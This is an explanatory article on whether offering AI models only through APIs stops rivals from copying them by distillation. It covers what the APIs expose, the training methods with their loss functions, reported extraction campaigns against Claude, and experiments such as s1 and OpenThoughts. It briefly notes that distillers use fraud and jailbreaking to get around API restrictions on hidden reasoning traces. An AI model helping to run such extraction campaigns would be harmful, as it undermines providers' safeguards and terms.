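# Whether offering an AI model only through an API can prevent its capabilities from being copied by distillation

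## What a developer withholds when it offers a model only through an API

Most developers of the strongest AI models keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends text, and the developer's computers run the model on it and return a response, so the customer never receives the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their leading language models this way, while some other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone may download.

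API-only access protects the developer's business and gives it some control over how people use the model. Because the developer runs every copy, it can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. But customers keep the model's answers, and a rival can collect them and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Whether API-only access can keep a capability from spreading depends on how much of it a rival can learn from those answers, and on what the rival could do without them.

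### From weights to an answer

A developer that offers a language model only through an API withholds the model's weights. These are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards without the developer's help.

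The model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a number. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a good model is answering a question about two numbers and has written "The greatest common divisor is". To use illustrative figures, it might give "21" a probability of 0.98 and most of the remainder to "7" and "3", which divide both numbers but are not the greatest divisor. "Paris" would get almost nothing. Someone who sees these probabilities learns which mistakes were close, as well as which answer the model picked.

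Developers build up this ability in stages. General training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the question about 1071 and 462, a base model may well produce a second exam question, because questions often come in lists in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce example answers that the developer supplies, such as a good solution to this question. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts without a solution to copy, a program checks which ones end in 21, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely.

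Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. This step-by-step text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the divisor question, a model would write something like "1071 is 2 × 462 + 147, 462 is 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21, so the answer is 21." On a hard problem, the trace may run to tens of thousands of tokens, including false starts and checks.

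### What crosses the API and what stays behind

The customer always receives the model's final answer, but usually not a readable reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the working that a customer sees for the divisor question is a summary by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text. The customer also receives the full trace in encrypted form. The customer's software sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Google similarly provides readable summaries and encrypted "thought signatures" for its Gemini models.

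The API also returns token counts, because customers pay by the token, including for hidden reasoning tokens. A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were used for reasoning. A customer would pay for all 1,186 but could read at most 162.

Tool calls are harder to hide than a model's reasoning. When a model works as an agent, it issues requests to search a database, edit a file or run a program. Very often the customer's own computer carries out these requests, so they have to arrive in readable form. A customer who uses a model to repair a large piece of software therefore sees the whole sequence of actions, even if the reasoning between them stays encrypted.

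Developers restrict access to token probabilities to different degrees. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, its API returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, and support varies by model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quoted an error message rejecting requests for probabilities from reasoning models, though one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic accepts software written for OpenAI's API, but the Chinese edition of its guide to this feature, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the probability setting as "ignored".

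The model's weights and activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each token, stay on the developer's servers. The developer also withholds the training data and the training method, including which maths problems it chose, how its programs checked the model's attempts, and which approaches it tried and abandoned. A company that distills its own model has all of this. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that insiders can train a smaller model on the larger one's internal probabilities or activations, while outsiders usually have only its outputs.

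Some of these omissions hinder a rival more than others. A rival without Anthropic's maths problems can create a new training set by writing its own problems and asking Claude to solve them, but it has no comparable way to obtain the weights.

### How a capability can reach a rival

The most direct way for a rival to get a model's capabilities is to obtain its weights, through theft, a leak or a deliberate release. The rival then has the complete model. A distiller instead trains another model on the first model's outputs. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a distiller does not break into the developer's systems to download weights or source code, and that the model remains a black box throughout. The distiller's model has its own weights and behaves like the first in some respects. A rival may also reach the same capability through its own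 research, without training on the first model's outputs, which is called independent replication.

Guarding the weights is a computer security problem. Even if a developer solved it perfectly, rivals could still train on the model's outputs (distillation) or do the research themselves (independent replication). Any argument that API-only access contains a model's capabilities has to account for both.

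It can be unclear whether a model counts as distilled from another. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives an example in *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in May 2026. A team uses a GPT model through the API to make a first batch of data, then trains a small specialised model on that data to convert PDF files to clean text. They run the small model over a great many documents and train a new model from scratch on the resulting text. Lambert leaves open whether this last model counts as distilled from GPT. GPT's outputs helped produce its training data, but nearly everything it learned came from the documents.

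### The strict and the loose sense of distillation

"Distillation" had a narrower meaning at first. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They trained the small model (the student) to match the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) assigned to every possible answer. For example, a good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Such ratios among the wrong answers show how the teacher generalises.

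"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" measured how much a small "student" network gains from learning a large "teacher" network's probabilities, using images of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images, and the student made 146 with ordinary training. When the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single setting that made the student guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could do so because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had indicated how much each image looked like a 3. These were small networks and an easy task, so the results are weak evidence about language models, but they show why a developer might hesitate to release full probabilities.

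Hinton and colleagues wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move into a model of a different form. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. If that is right, a developer that withholds the weights is withholding only one form of the knowledge, and every answer it sells through the API gives the customer a sample of the mapping.

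The meaning of "distillation" broadened almost at once. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year (2015), credits "knowledge distillation" to Hinton and colleagues but applies the term to any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Today the word usually means training one model on text that another produced. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026), would rather call this "synthetic data". He adds that distillation in the strict sense is impossible through an API, which does not expose the right information. This is true of the full probability distribution, but slightly too strong for the models that still return 20 probabilities per position. Sokhansanj extends the term further, to cases where a stronger model scores a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

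For the divisor question, strict distillation would train the student on the teacher's probabilities, which are 0.98 for "21" and small for "7", "3" and every other token. Loose distillation would train it on the sentence "The greatest common divisor is 21", along with any working the API returned. Disputes over API access nearly always concern loose distillation.

### A contested label

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs on a large scale, which it called "distillation attacks". Its post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), also describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that AI developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A Frontier Model Forum brief published the same day separates "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation.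 The training procedure can be identical in both, but authorized distillation takes place inside a company or under a permissive licence, while adversarial distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms.

Lambert objects to the label for that reason. In Interconnects he called it "a horrible term" because it ties a standard technique to the fraud and jailbreaking (prompting a model to get around its restrictions) that some companies used to gain access to models or extract more from them. He would call that conduct jailbreaking or abuse. The technique itself is common. Lambert says the open Olmo models he helped build learned from a mix of open and closed models. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally distill one another.

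The wording matters because a rule against distillation itself would cover university groups and small firms, whereas a rule against false identities would not. "Extraction campaign" is a more exact name for organised, large-scale querying that breaks a provider's terms to collect training data.

### The argument that API-only access contains a capability

Developers and governments rarely set out in one place why selling only outputs should keep a capability from rivals. Put together from what they say and do, the argument has four premises:

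1. A model's outputs carry too little information for a rival to rebuild the capability from them.
2. The developer can block attempts to collect outputs on the scale that training requires.
3. The developer or a government can trace violations to those responsible and punish them.
4. Rivals cannot reach the capability by their own research, at least not for as long as containment matters.

The first three premises all concern distillation, and any one of them would be enough to prevent it if it held completely. For example, if training on the outputs gave a student model nothing of value, it would hardly matter who collected them. The fourth premise has to hold in any case, because measures that protect outputs do not stop a rival that doesn't need them. Nobody claims that any of the first three holds completely, and developers rely on them in combination. Hidden reasoning makes each answer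 less useful, monitoring limits how many answers a rival gets, and the threat of penalties deters some rivals from trying.

Whether the first premise holds depends largely on what "the capability" means. Outputs may contain too little information to recreate Claude as a whole but enough to teach a student model to solve divisor problems or write decent code. Lambert writes in Interconnects that reinforcement learning at scale relies on the student's own attempts, which text from another model cannot replace. That is a reason to think outputs are not enough to reproduce frontier capabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, complains that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

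On the second premise, Lambert thinks that fully restricting distillation is "almost impossible" when requests come from many scattered accounts. Anthropic reports a similar difficulty, with new accounts appearing as it bans old ones, but it continues to invest in detection. The third premise depends on law as well as evidence, and Sokhansanj doubts that breaking a provider's terms of service is, by itself, an offence under the main US computer-crime statute. A penalty imposed after the student model exists also does not undo the training, and if the rival has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

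Anthropic comes closest to asserting the fourth premise when it says that the rapid advances of the Chinese developers "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It has an interest in the claim, which it uses to defend export controls on chips, and Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor. Even if the claim is true, it is a problem for containment. The more a rival's progress came from outputs, the stronger the support for the fourth premise and the weaker the support for the first three, because the outputs were informative and the rival managed to collect them. If the progress came mostly from the rival's own research, the fourth premise is the one that failed. In either case, a rival that has caught up has defeated containment. Tighter control of the API would help against distillation but would do nothing about a competent research team.

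## How a student model is trained on another model's outputs

A company that wants to learn from a rival's model (the teacher) sends it prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. It usually then trains the student further with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Some methods instead mix the teacher's answers into the reinforcement learning, but *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) favours completing fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

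### Prompts, answers and filters

To train its student to repair software, the company needs more than a prompt such as "fix the date bug". It needs the code from before the repair, the libraries that the code depends on, a safe place to run it, and tests that fail before a correct repair and pass after it. Engineers call this set-up an environment.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post written after his Interconnects article, Lambert puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Anyone who can pay can get a teacher model to answer that many, but good prompts and environments take work to create. Lambert says getting the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts that come with environments for later reinforcement learning.

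The problems also have to match the student's ability. If it makes eight attempts at a problem and all eight succeed, each attempt earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over another. The same happens if all eight fail. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, therefore removed prompts that their model solved too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that such training uses. As the student improves, more of its problems become too easy and the company has to find harder ones.

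The company must also choose a teacher, and a smaller, less obvious model often teaches better than the strongest one. Lambert says that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples, have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models. The third version of OpenThoughts contains answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model (Guha, Marten and colleagues, *OpenThoughts*, 2025).

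The company then filters the responses. For the earlier divisor question, it could request several solutions and keep those that end in 21. This removes wrong answers but not bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Many tasks have no answer key, so companies also use another model to judge quality. They remove duplicates as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes choosing prompts and filtering responses as crucial to getting the best performance from distillation.

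### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from what the company wants. Which loss the company can use depends on what it can see of the teacher.

Hinton and colleagues had the student match the teacher's probabilities, which a language model computes from a raw score *z* for each token. They first divided the scores by a number τ, the temperature:

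pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature evens them out. If a teacher gives "21" a probability of 0.98, "7" 0.015 and "3" 0.005, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. The loss then compares the teacher's softened probabilities *p* with the student's *q*, computed at the same temperature:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

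This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Without the softening, the wrong answers would hardly affect the sum, because their probabilities are close to zero. Where the right answer is known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for predicting it. They multiplied the softened term by τ², because a higher temperature otherwise weakens that term's influence on the weights.

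The full calculation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. If an API returns only 20 probabilities per position, a truncated version is still possible, but if it returns none, neither version is. There is also no simple way to compare the two models' probabilities unless both models divide text into the same tokens.

### Training on the teacher's text

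Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended the idea from single words to whole sentences. They worked on machine translation, where they wanted a small model to match a large one's probability for every possible translation. There are far too many translations to add up, so they kept one that the teacher rated highly and trained the student to make it likely:

L = −log q(y | x) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

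Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the teacher's answer and *yₜ* is its token at position *t*. If the teacher wrote "21" and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.1.

Kim and Rush's best student translated nearly as well as its teacher and ran ten times faster, although they acknowledged that keeping one sentence seems like a crude approximation. In German–English translation, the sentence they kept had on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

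This loss is the one used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the examples. It requires only the teacher's text, which every API returns. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard baseline for learning from models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Withholding probabilities makes copying less efficient, but the text still carries information about them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to training tools, says that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Someone who asked the divisor question a thousand times would get "21" about 980 times and "7" about 15 times. But the estimate is poor for rare answers. Hinton and colleagues found useful information in the difference between probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, and measuring that difference by sampling would take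 an impractical number of answers to a single question.

A bigger obstacle is that the main providers hide the reasoning trace, which is the most useful text from a reasoning model. Lambert thinks that fine-tuning data without the teacher's reasoning would be very hard to train on, and says that distillers get around the API's intended behaviour to obtain that reasoning.

### Scoring the student's own text

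When people use a student model, it continues from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. It might begin the divisor problem with "1071 is 2 × 462 + 157", when the remainder is 147. A good teacher rarely makes that mistake, so its solutions rarely show how to recover from it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues explain in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) that such an early error can cascade, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

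On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. A common loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L = average over the student's texts of Σₜ [log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

If the student gave "157" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.001, their log probabilities differ by log 300, or about 5.7. This large penalty falls on the token where the student went wrong. Thinking Machines describes a similar case, in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The phrases that begin this approach are penalised, but the wrong final answer is not, because it follows predictably from what the student had already written.

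The forward version of this loss averages over the teacher's text instead, which trains the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might write. A small student often cannot do that without also giving probability to text that the teacher would almost never produce. *MiniLLM* (2023) explains that the reverse version lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most common behaviour and ignore the rest. This makes the student's text less varied, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

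Reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for each token of a text that the student wrote. OpenAI's API returns probabilities only for its own model's answers, so a customer cannot submit a student's answer and get the probabilities for it. A company can get them from its own models and from open-weight ones. Training a student this way, called on-policy distillation, can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines cite figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which used 17,920 GPU hours to train one student with reinforcement learning and 1,800 with on-policy distillation, which produced a better maths score.

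### On-policy training from text alone

Researchers have looked for ways to get some of this benefit without the teacher's probabilities. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), such a method has to extract guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to whatever the student currently writes.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, did this with a second model called a discriminator. They collected 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat. During training the student answered the same prompts, and the discriminator gave each response a score *D*. They trained the discriminator to minimise

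−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response)),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the discriminator gets better at scoring the teacher's response above the student's. The student received the score of its own response as a reward, so it improved by becoming harder to tell apart from GPT-5-Chat.

The discriminator has to keep learning along with the student. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 training steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When both models kept learning, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same teacher responses. The experiment covered general chat with responses of at most 1,536 tokens, so it is weak evidence about long reasoning or agent work. The teacher answers each prompt only once, before training begins, so banning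 the account that collected the answers would not stop the training afterwards.

### Combining several teachers

Companies also use on-policy distillation to merge their own models. In *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with one fine-tuned model and used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from it, for maths, instruction following and software repair. The student, a fresh copy of the starting model, then answered prompts from all three areas. The matching specialist scored each answer token by token, and training reduced the reverse KL divergence between the student and that specialist. The merged model kept 91 to 95% of the specialists' gains in each area. Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights.

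The researchers then replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths. The student scored 52% on the 2026 AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 65% when the specialist was the teacher and 54% before any distillation. With a variant of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. The student's text was too unlike the new teacher's, so most of the feedback penalised unlikely tokens and gave little indication of what to write instead.

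A stronger teacher can therefore harm the student's performance even when its probabilities are fully available. However, the Xiaomi result comes from one substitution in one area. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that success depends on the two models having compatible thinking patterns and the teacher having abilities that are really new to the student. Thinking Machines did better with an outside teacher after first fine-tuning the student on 400,000 examples from a similar model, which probably brought the student and teacher closer together.

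A distiller with only API access cannot use a proprietary model as one of these scoring teachers, but it can use the model's text in the fine-tuning that comes before the specialists are trained. Ma and colleagues used text from other models at that stage, including instruction-following examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

### Grading and cleaning data

A teacher model can also grade a student's attempts. This helps with tasks such as summarizing a contract, where a simple program can't judge the result the way it can check a numerical answer. The company training the student writes a rubric, perhaps with points for naming both parties, giving the correct end date and inventing nothing. The teacher scores each summary against the rubric, and reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. The student learns from the teacher's judgement without copying its text.

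Anthropic said that one campaign it detected, of about 150,000 exchanges, included grading of this kind. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning used about 175,000 attempts to train a fairly small model in maths alone. Grading each attempt once would have taken more exchanges than that whole campaign. Lambert also calls graders "messy" and thinks the strongest models cost too much to use this way throughout a large training run. He thinks a small experiment, or data to start off an in-house model, is more likely.

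A more ordinary use of the teacher is to clean data. The company gives it existing material, such as a rambling forum answer, and asks for a clear worked solution. In Interconnects, Lambert calls most distillation "rather benign" work of this sort, which uses many tokens to get a few good ones. Many models can do it, so losing access to one would not matter much.

### What the text costs

Lambert estimated that the two larger campaigns Anthropic reported, with 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges, amounted to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table compares this with well-known fine-tuning sets, using an illustrative price of 20 dollars per million output tokens. The sizes of the first three come from *Lecture 7* of the same online textbook, and the rest from Lambert.

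| Text | Prompts or exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | about 10 million | $200 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | about 500 million | $10,000 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | $200,000 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning set (2025) | not given | 20 billion | $400,000 |
| Two largest reported Claude campaigns | 16.4 million | 150–400 billion | $3–8 million |

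The last row is 7.5 to 20 times the size of the Olmo 3 set, and Lambert thinks a tenfold increase on that set would be very reasonable. The dollar figures are rough. They price every token as output and exclude input tokens, which can be numerous when an agent sends its whole history with each request. Anthropic did not say whether the traffic came through the API, the chat app or its coding tool, and subscription pricing would change the cost. If the token counts include hidden reasoning, the distillers also paid for a lot of text they could not read.

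Stanford University's AI Index estimated in 2024 that the computing power to train GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about 78 million dollars. Three to eight million dollars is 4 to 10% of that, and newer frontier models have very probably cost more. But the smaller sum buys only text, so the distiller still has to train or obtain a base model, build environments and pay for its own training runs. For a company short of chips, bought text mainly replaces the computing it would otherwise need to generate examples. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that Olmo 3's developers spent about 4.9 million GPU hours generating examples.

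### Why reinforcement learning limits copying

Reinforcement learning trains a student model on its own attempts, which a distiller cannot buy from the teacher's API. If the student tries a problem eight times and succeeds three times, the training uses the five failures as well as the three successes. A perfect solution from the teacher contains no information about what went wrong in those five attempts. Each update changes the student's behavior a little, so the distiller has to generate new attempts, often for hundreds of rounds.

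Generating attempts takes most of the computation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes using about 14 times as much computing to generate text as to update the weights, with attempts averaging over 10,000 tokens in the reasoning models. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), the basic training run used 64 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to train on them. The distiller has to supply that hardware itself, however much text it has bought.

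The limit is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a teacher can help the student reach them. Suppose a student solves a kind of physics problem once in a thousand tries. With eight attempts at a problem, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, so nearly all the computation is wasted. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%.

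Lambert thinks distillation is probably most useful when a company enters a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. A rival could collect some prompts, get a frontier model's solutions and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. It would still need more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning afterwards. The first set of examples may be small compared with a full fine-tuning set, which has billions of tokens, so a provider that blocks only very large collections could miss it.

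## What controlled experiments show about the capability that transfers

Researchers can measure how much a teacher model's answers improve a student model by taking a student with public weights, training it on a known set of those answers, and testing it before and after. An outsider cannot tell how much text bought through an API improved a commercial model without knowing what the model could do beforehand and what else went into its training.

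### Imitations of ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early student models were Alpaca and Vicuna, which two research groups built from Meta's LLaMA model in early 2023. Alpaca's developers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on 52,000 prompts with answers from an OpenAI model. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as judged by GPT-4. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues wrote in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such claims had convinced many people that the top AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage, and they set out to test this.

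"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations. The text was free and came from conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, a public research collection, and chatbots on two Discord servers. The researchers did not need OpenAI's API to collect it, so OpenAI could not have stopped them by closing their accounts.

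About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, programming and factual question answering, the students did no better than the base models they started from, and training them on more ChatGPT text did not help.

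The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time before the training and 81% afterwards. In one example, a user asks how one kind of reinforcement learning algorithm improves on an older kind. The student's answer has an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but its content is wrong throughout, which a crowd worker without expertise in the subject could easily miss.

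Narrow training data worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate student models on them. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Student | Before training | After general ChatGPT text | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
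| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

With targeted data, the larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Much of this gain may not have been new knowledge, since 6,000 examples can cover only a few of the facts in Wikipedia. The test also requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so the targeted examples may mainly have taught the student to reply with a name or a date, while the general conversations taught it to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that a conflict between conversational data and the tests caused the lower scores.

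"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes its overall result to the limits of the base model. Scores stayed flat as the researchers added ChatGPT text, but rose steadily when they moved to a larger base model. The ChatGPT text amounted to perhaps a thousandth of what a base model sees in its general training, and they thought it unreasonable to expect so little text to make up the difference. On this view, a model gets its capabilities mainly from general training, and fine-tuning teaches it to use what it has already learned. Imitating a more knowledgeable teacher could even do harm, because training a student to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it to guess.

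The evidence had gaps, some of which the researchers pointed out. They used model size as a stand-in for base model quality and tried only plain fine-tuning on easily collected data.

### What reasoning traces changed

The student models of 2023 learned from finished answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose full reasoning traces anyone could read, along with several smaller models trained on R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these students included Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 examples, without using reinforcement learning.

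In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the 32-billion-weight student solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 26.7% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 at the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1%, R1 71.5% and the Qwen model 49.0%.

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight model, without a teacher. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1 project step by step, reports that this model scored 47.0% on the same competition, more than 25 points below the distilled one. Reinforcement learning did succeed on a much larger base model, raising its score from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The smaller model probably produced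 too few successful attempts of its own to learn from, and the large model's traces made up for that.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature for a rival, because the student's developer pays only to copy what the teacher's developer paid to discover. However, it rests on a single reinforcement learning run by one company. DeepSeek also had its own model's raw reasoning traces, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually don't give customers their models' raw traces today.

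Muennighoff and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples can be enough for a large improvement. They sent about 59,000 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API at the time returned a usable reasoning trace, and chose 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU hours. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for its teacher. It rose to 56.7% when the researchers extended the student's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever its reasoning was about to end.

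At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU hour, the training cost about 20 dollars. That excludes the cost of producing the other 58,000 traces and selecting among them. The selection mattered a great deal, since training on a random 1,000 examples gave a score of only 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours and gave 53.3%, a gain of one problem on the 30-problem AIME. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were of similar length and its training equally efficient, its 32-billion-weight student would have taken around 5,300 GPU hours, or 16,000 dollars.

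Guha and colleagues instead used a small student and a lot of data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. Training made five passes over roughly 10 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for a model of this size, or very roughly 1,500 hours on one H100.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
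| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (short programs) | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| CodeElo (programming contests) | 5.5 | 31.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice part (specialist questions) | 12.7 | 10.2 |

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 smaller experiments to find a good recipe. The choice of questions mattered a lot, with the best and worst sources of programming questions 17 points apart. Removing wrong answers had almost no effect, so the team left out the correctness filter that many other projects use.

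Long traces were essential. In one experiment, the researchers took 12,000 examples and cut the passages in which the teacher doubts and rechecks its work, which reduced the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 300. A student trained on the full traces scored 34% on the 2024 AIME, and one trained on the shortened traces scored 5%. The same Qwen model scores 15% without this training, so the shortened traces made it worse. Cutting so much probably left many traces incoherent, and a well-written summary might do less damage.

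### Whether the traces taught the students to reason

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student's general training had included large amounts of reasoning, and that their 1,000 examples only activated an ability it already had. This is close to what Gudibande and colleagues had said about fine-tuning. On this interpretation, the results do not refute the 2023 study, even though that study found no improvement in problem solving.

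The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 training examples as correct, yet the student model improved greatly after training on them. Little of that improvement can have come from the mathematical content, so the student probably learned a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

The diminishing returns to more data support the same conclusion. Different projects used R1 as the teacher for students with 32 billion parameters, which scored 56.7% on AIME after training on 1,000 examples, 63.3% after 17,000 and 72.6% after 800,000. Training on 1,000 examples raised the score by 30 points from a starting point of 26.7%, and using 800,000 added about 16 more. The projects used different questions and test conditions, so only the general pattern is reliable.

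Other findings are harder to explain as activation alone. Sixteen points is still a lot, and on many tests Guha and colleagues' small student was still improving at a million examples. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 of their examples, its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 0.3% to 30.3%, while the Qwen student's rose from 8.0% to 41.0% with the same examples. If Llama already had the ability to solve these problems, it hardly ever showed before training. The two models gained a similar amount and the one that started higher finished higher, which suggests that the traces add some capability themselves and that the base model still matters.

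The 2023 study was therefore wrong if we take it to mean that fine-tuning on another model's text cannot improve problem solving. Its narrower findings are still well supported. Imitation worked in 2023 on the kind of task that the data covered, and the later projects likewise trained and tested their models on maths, code and science. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge, did not improve. The later projects changed both the base models and the data, so their results don't show which change mattered more. Training the original LLaMA models on modern traces would help to separate the two effects.

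If a few examples are enough to bring out an ability, a rival with a strong base model needs very little text from the teacher, which limits what an API provider can hope to prevent. The 59,000 requests to Gemini were less than half the 150,000 exchanges in the smallest campaign for which Anthropic gave figures. A rival with a weak base model would need much more text and would get less from it.

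### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

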